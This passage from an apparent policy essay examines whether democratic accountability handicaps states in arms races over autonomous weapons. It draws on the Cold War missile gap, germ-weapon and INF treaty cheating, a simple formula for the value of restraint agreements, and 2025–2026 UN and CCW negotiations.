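In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, American intelligence then forecast 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. Army and Navy intelligence expected about 140. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from an American missile build-up, expected a number towards the top of the range. But so did the State Department's own analysts, who had much less to gain, so self-interest can't explain the whole error.

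According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the real number was four, so the forecast was 35 to 50 times too high. The United States had 40 ICBMs by 1961, so the gap was in its favour.

Several groups gained from the mistake. The US government started or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, which benefited the armed services and their suppliers. It also expanded science education and financial help for students. The mistake gave Democrats running for president in 1960 a strong line of attack, and John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Day rejects the common story that officials had not told Kennedy the truth until he took office. In a recorded conversation as president, Kennedy suggested that the Eisenhower administration had spread the idea of a missile gap too, according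 to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

Khrushchev's bluff about how many missiles the Soviet Union had helped him only briefly. He wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete, but they built faster instead. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a problem of private information. If the Soviet Union had shown how few missiles it had, the United States would have had less reason to race, but Khrushchev would have had to give up his bluff.

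Secret intelligence corrected the error, not public debate. In early 1960, a working group of intelligence officers found only one operational Soviet ICBM site, according to a history published by the Department of Defense. This contradicted the official estimate, but the argument continued. U-2 spy planes and then Corona satellites provided much better evidence. In September 1961, an estimate reproduced in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the number at about 50.

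A programme can keep its supporters after the false belief that started it has been corrected. The build-up continued despite the correction, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

The missile gap complicates the handicap claim because public accountability helped to speed up the arms race. Politicians won votes by saying the country was behind, and secrecy prevented voters from checking. In a 2019 Democratic presidential debate, Andrew Yang similarly said the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China", according to an article republished by the Carnegie Endowment (2019). A comparable mistake about autonomy might last longer than the missile gap did, because a satellite can photograph a launcher but not the software setting that lets a weapon choose its own targets. Treaty inspectors face the same problem.

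### When the fear is justified

Underestimating a rival can be dangerous too. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the United States had underestimated future Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so in which it expected a missile gap. The missile gap, he wrote, had created a myth that it always exaggerated Soviet strength. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen steeply from its 1956–1961 level, which doesn't fit the idea of an endless upward spiral. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) makes a related criticism of people who think an opponent will stand down if the United States stops first, calling their account of arms races "simplistic" and "reductionist".

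The 1961 estimate was not entirely reassuring, because American analysts concluded that the Soviet Union wanted more medium-range missiles than they had supposed, and most of those could reach NATO targets in Europe. The United States had also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and given its own a low priority. It launched a satellite only four months after Sputnik, but the shock of Sputnik helped to produce the exaggerated fears that followed.

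Deterrence may also require speed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a race for dominance through AI endangers every state, but it also calls AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength. An army that needs a person to approve every shot might be unable to stop a large drone attack, and an enemy that knows this has more reason to launch one.

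Automated threats could deter in a different way. Michael Horowitz imagined the 1962 Cuban missile crisis with American ships programmed to fire on any vessel that broke the blockade. In theory, the decision to start a war would then rest with the Soviet Union. But the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* explains that Moscow would have to believe the ships were autonomous, and that a malfunction could start the war anyway.

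A rival may also exploit caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one scenario, the leader pauses because it fears losing control of the technology, while the other state races to overtake it, so safety "acts as a handicap". If both states fear a disaster enough, though, both prefer to pause. The model fits autonomous weapons poorly because accidents with these weapons usually threaten far fewer people than a loss of control over superintelligence would, so fear of an accident is less likely to stop both sides from racing.

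A government can reasonably act before it is sure that it is behind. If ignoring a real gap would do ten times as much harm as reacting to a false one, it should react whenever it thinks the chance of a real gap is greater than one in eleven. This is a good argument for paying for better intelligence, spare factories and realistic training, but a much weaker one for skipping tests, because unreliable weapons would make a real gap worse.

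### Citing the other side

Americans often cite China as a reason to hurry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the Trump administration among critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. Roussel and colleagues report that, after a public call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to a plan by the Chinese company Alibaba to invest more than $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. Both examples concern AI in general, but Palmer Luckey and Palantir openly made the same argument about weapons in early 2026. Hegseth told an audience in January 2026 that to win, the armed forces had to "accelerate like hell", though he did not name a rival in that passage.

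Equally direct Chinese statements from 2025 and 2026 are harder to find, perhaps because Beijing has less need to persuade a legislature or the public. But Bresnick found that Chinese experts have the same fear, with each side worried that the gap is moving in the other's favour. If they mean the same gap, at least one side is wrong, but the fear gives both a reason to speed up.

Battlefield evidence may now do more to drive an arms race than speeches about whose government is less constrained. Kempkey and colleagues expect smaller wars to accelerate military competition in AI by showing other countries what works and spreading it among them. They describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. Each Russian, Chinese or American copy of Iran's Shahed drone gives other countries a more concrete reason to hurry than those speeches do.

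## Would a handicap strengthen the case for restraint agreements?

A government that fears losing an arms race can also try to slow its rivals through restraint agreements. People who accept the handicap claim disagree about such agreements because the claim can support arguments both for and against them.

### Levelling and cheating

The case for an agreement is that it would level the contest. If voters, courts and legislators will hold a democracy back anyway, it gives up little by promising restraint and gains whatever restraint its rival promises in return. This argument needs four premises:

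1. The democracy would hold back without an agreement. Germany did so with armed drones, but only for a time, and the Pentagon is now trying to speed up.
2. Its rival would otherwise press ahead. Russia kept developing the V2U after it had killed civilians, which supports this. The Chinese army's insistence that a human commander keep the final decision is some evidence against it.
3. The rival would sign.
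4. The rival would then mostly comply.

The case against an agreement is that an open society would keep a promise that a closed one breaks. It also needs four premises:

1. A democracy keeps its word, because journalists, legislators and courts can expose or punish a violation. This is plausible for large programmes, though Israel kept its drone strikes officially secret for years.
2. A closed society can cheat without others finding out.
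3. Cheating brings a military advantage before the other side can catch up.
4. Keeping the promise costs the democracy weapons that it would otherwise have had.

The two arguments conflict over how much a democracy gives up by promising restraint. Levelling is most attractive if the democracy was never going to build the weapon, while cheating by the rival does the most harm if it was. So anyone who thinks accountability already severely handicaps democracies can't also object that they would give up a great deal under a treaty. They could still argue that the treaty would make a temporary handicap permanent, or that the rival wouldn't comply.

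### A formula

A simple formula for the value of an agreement to the democracy includes both arguments:

value = q·R − (1 − a)·C

R is what the democracy would gain if its rival fully complied, and q is the probability that the rival does. C is what the democracy would lose by complying itself. The handicap, a, is the share of C that the democracy already loses because accountability holds it back. The numbers are only illustrative.

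Suppose R is 10, C is 8 and the rival has a 50% chance of complying, so q is 0.5. Without a handicap, the agreement is worth 5 − 8 = −3, and the democracy should refuse it. If a is 0.6, the democracy has only 3.2 left to lose, and the agreement is worth 5 − 3.2 = 1.8. The agreement breaks even when a is 0.375. The table shows how much its value depends on q.

| Chance that the rival complies (q) | Value with no handicap (a = 0) | Value with a = 0.6 | Handicap needed to break even |
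|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.0 | +5.8 | None |
| 0.5 | −3.0 | +1.8 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 | −5.5 | −0.7 | 0.69 |

With a handicap of 0.6, the agreement stops being worthwhile once q falls below 0.32. A handicap therefore strengthens the case for an agreement, but only because the democracy gives up less by promising restraint. It doesn't make the rival more likely to keep its own promise.

The formula leaves out some important factors. Complying does more harm to an honest country if its rival cheats, because the country may face weapons it can't match, and less harm if it can detect cheating early and withdraw. A democracy that wrongly believes its rival is complying may also neglect its defences. But even one country's restraint may benefit civilians, and the formula omits that too.

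### Why would the rival sign?

The levelling argument has a bargaining problem. If a democracy will hold back anyway, its rival can enjoy that restraint without promising anything.

Suppose the rival has the same R and C and is certain that the democracy would comply. The handicap already gives the rival a share a of the democracy's restraint without an agreement, so signing gains it only (1 − a)·10. If the rival intends to comply, it also loses 8, and signing is worthwhile for it only if a is below 0.2. But at q = 0.5 the democracy needs a to be above 0.375, so no value of a makes signing worthwhile for both. Both can gain only if q is above 0.64.

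At a = 0.6, an honest rival would lose 4 by signing, while a rival that plans to cheat would gain up to 4. A heavily handicapped democracy should therefore be suspicious of a rival that is eager to sign, and should lower its estimate of q.

A democracy that really can't build autonomous weapons isn't tempted to cheat on a restraint agreement, so it has little to trade. The usual description of the problem as a prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit this case, because in a prisoner's dilemma both sides would be better off cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called the problem a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*, a summary of an article by the legal scholar Mark Tsagas.

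A rival might still offer something in return for a promise of restraint if it expects the handicap to disappear in a war. Ukraine's experience suggests that publics relax their demands when survival is at stake, so a treaty that still held in wartime would restrain the democracy after public pressure had eased. But the treaty would also be worth less to the democracy. If a drops from 0.6 to 0.1 when war breaks out, the value of the agreement falls from +1.8 to −2.2. A state should therefore judge an agreement mainly by how handicapped the state would be when it most needed the weapon.

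### If there is no handicap

If a is zero, a democracy has no special reason to want an agreement. It faces the ordinary arms control problem and, with the numbers above, should sign only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will comply. It still has reason to fear cheating, because a closed society can hide a programme more easily even if accountability doesn't slow democracies down.

An agreement could still be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to regime type. If the weapon is unreliable or likely to hit friendly troops, a state loses little by giving it up. With C at 3 instead of 8, a state without a handicap gains from an agreement whenever q is above 0.3. Both sides may also want to avoid a race in which each cuts testing because it fears the other.

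Accountability might even make agreements less attractive to democracies. If fear of casualties leads them to adopt sentry guns and other life-saving systems sooner than autocracies do, they would have to give up more under a broad ban. The formula could represent this with a negative a. A ban limited to weapons that search for and attack people would avoid part of the problem, because it would still allow ship defences and interceptors.

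### Germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, is the best historical example for the cheating argument. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an agency that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

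It is much less clear that the treaty hurt the United States. President Richard Nixon had renounced germ weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. The US had therefore already given up nearly everything the treaty would require it to give up, so a was close to 1. But Nixon's reasons were largely strategic, because his advisers doubted that the weapons were militarily useful and thought nuclear weapons were enough of a deterrent. When the Soviet Union cheated, the US lost the gain it had hoped for, but the treaty had taken away almost nothing that the US had planned to keep.

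The Soviet side also shows that a closed society may not believe an open one, even when the open one is honest. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own until he visited American sites in December 1991. American journalists and legislators could have exposed a violation, but that did not convince a Soviet official who assumed that every government lied.

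### Missiles in Europe

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much better inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union, a closed society, had destroyed 1,846 of them, more than twice as many as the United States, which had destroyed 846.

NATO began deploying the American missiles in late 1983 despite huge protests in Western Europe, which might have surprised an early believer in the handicap claim. The deployment gave Moscow something to bargain for, though Mikhail Gorbachev's wish to reduce tension and military spending probably mattered at least as much. If the protesters had blocked the missiles, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to give up its own.

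The treaty's later years support the cheating argument. Inspections ended in 2001, and American officials later said that by the mid-2000s Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States, an open society, still kept to the treaty for five more years, leaving in August 2019. This probably put it at little disadvantage in Europe, where it could reach the same targets from aircraft and ships. The disadvantage may have been greater in Asia, because China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of the missiles it banned. A two-country agreement on autonomous weapons would also leave other countries free to build them.

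### Inspecting software

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the main obstacle to arms control is monitoring. Inspectors have to see enough to be confident that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If inspectors need to see more than the state can safely show, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the disputes over Iraq's weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

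Their theory suggests that secrecy would help an autocracy cheat on an agreement but also makes its promises to comply less credible, even when it wants to keep them. A closed society has more to lose by letting inspectors in than an open one, whose budgets, hearings and newspapers already reveal so much about its forces that inspectors may tell an enemy little more.

Autonomy worsens the trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk could check what came out of the gate. But a permitted drone and a banned one might be the same aircraft with different software, so inspectors would have to examine the code. An enemy could learn from that code how the weapon recognises its targets and therefore how to fool it, as US Marines fooled a camera with cardboard boxes. Even complete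 access would not give lasting assurance, since the owner could load new software onto every drone the day after the inspectors left.

The rules would also have to cover how militaries use the weapons. Horowitz and Kahn, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argue that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on how people use it. The same system could be acceptable against missiles over open sea but not over a town. A treaty limited to weapons would also exclude decision-support systems such as Maven.

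In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution. Armed forces would keep sealed records showing that a person had ordered each attack, and inspectors could examine selected records later. Cryptographic codes would reveal any tampering. The scheme would protect most of the software's secrets, but it would not reveal attacks that the armed forces never recorded. Negotiators could also regulate physical features, for example by requiring a radio link to an operator. Ukrainians found no such link in the wreckage of later V2Us, but wreckage becomes available only after someone has used the weapon.

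Because software is easy to switch, there is also a limit to how much a state can gain by cheating. If an honest state keeps supervised versions of the same weapons, it could remove the human approval step soon after discovering a violation. It would still lag in testing and training, but it would not need to build factories first. Cheating on autonomy may therefore be easier to hide than cheating on missiles, but the advantage may not last as long.

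### How states vote

Votes at the United Nations do not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly asked negotiators to finish drafting elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The vote was 164 to 6, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States and Israel voted against it alongside Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained, but so did Poland and Argentina.

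The table compares this vote with two others on the same day and with an earlier one in the Assembly's disarmament committee. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) records the committee vote.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
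| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Military AI, Assembly, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |

The American position changed while the country remained a democracy, so a change of president explains the shift better than regime type does. The United States supported the 2023 resolution. It also supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats said the 2025 text risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology.

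The resolutions are not binding, and supporting one does not commit a state to a particular treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published after that year's committee vote, called the text a "modest approach" that did not require further consultations. The resolution's 31 sponsors included Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, but also Cuba and Venezuela. In October 2026 the number of supporters rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

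Military ambitions and threats seem to predict a state's position on restraint agreements better than its form of government does. Ireland and New Zealand have few plans for autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a ban. Poland borders Russia and Belarus and has more reason to be cautious about one. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) blamed India, Israel, Russia and the United States for exploiting the need for consensus in the Geneva talks. All of these states except Russia elect their governments competitively.

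### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts specific weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a definition. Campaigners hoped the review conference from 16 to 21 November would start treaty negotiations.

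Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. Løvold's employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but the account is unusually detailed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. By Friday afternoon, they were discussing a "framework protocol", though few seemed to know what the term meant.

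A late draft told states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. They will decide only at the end whether it should be legally binding.

The United States and Russia resisted a treaty for different stated reasons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Washington preferred voluntary norms, while Moscow said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The article also cites campaigners' count of 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks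 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised the outcome but accepted that people might view it less favorably.

Russia's delegation reportedly said that it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Diplomats from democracies often use a similar tactic, saying that their legislature will never ratify a concession. A closed government can also limit what its negotiators may accept, and other delegations are even less likely to find out whether the excuse is true.

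American opposition is consistent with the formula, but it doesn't fit the levelling argument. A government that expected public pressure to keep holding it back should be interested in binding its rivals. The Trump administration has instead tried to remove the barriers to adoption, which pushes a towards zero and means the United States would give up more under any agreement. The administration may also doubt that Russia or China would comply, or it may just want freedom to act, whatever its rivals do.

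### A treaty without the great powers

Supporters of a treaty could move negotiations out of the CCW. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, quotes Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, who thinks they are increasingly prepared to do so. Rauf expects the decision to depend on what the next two years of talks produce. The model is the Oslo Process, through which states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China.

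A treaty that neither Russia nor China joins offers almost no levelling to a state worried about either of them. With q at zero, the formula gives −(1 − a)·C, which is never positive. Such a treaty could still be worthwhile for states that were not going to build the weapons. It might also discourage others by making the weapons disreputable or companies and banks reluctant to deal in them.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines shows that states can abandon a promise when threatened by a rival that never made it. Russia never joined the treaty, and after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave. The United Nations reported that the General Assembly still backed the treaty in December 2025 by 159 votes to 1, with only Russia opposed. The withdrawals weaken the idea that a treaty traps an open society, because these democracies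 left legally within about a year of deciding that they needed mines. They also give a rival a reason to doubt that a democracy would keep its promise in a crisis.

### Smaller promises

States have also found it hard to agree on voluntary rules. In February 2026, a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, produced a non-binding pledge on human oversight, risk assessment and testing. Fewer than half of the countries present signed it, and neither the United States nor China did, according to Hayadan. Judging by the American complaint about global governance, governments may refuse even a non-binding pledge because they fear that voluntary rules will grow into binding ones.

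In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on something narrower, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't provide for inspections, so neither side can verify that the other is complying. But each leader gives up almost nothing by complying, because he has strong reasons of his own not to let software start a nuclear war. In the formula, a is close to 1 for both countries, and their own interests restrain them as voters supposedly restrain a democracy.

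A year later, the United States, Britain and France joined Russia in voting against the resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution went further than the statement, demanding human control over the wider command and communications systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". So the vote does not show that any of the four wants machines to make launch decisions.
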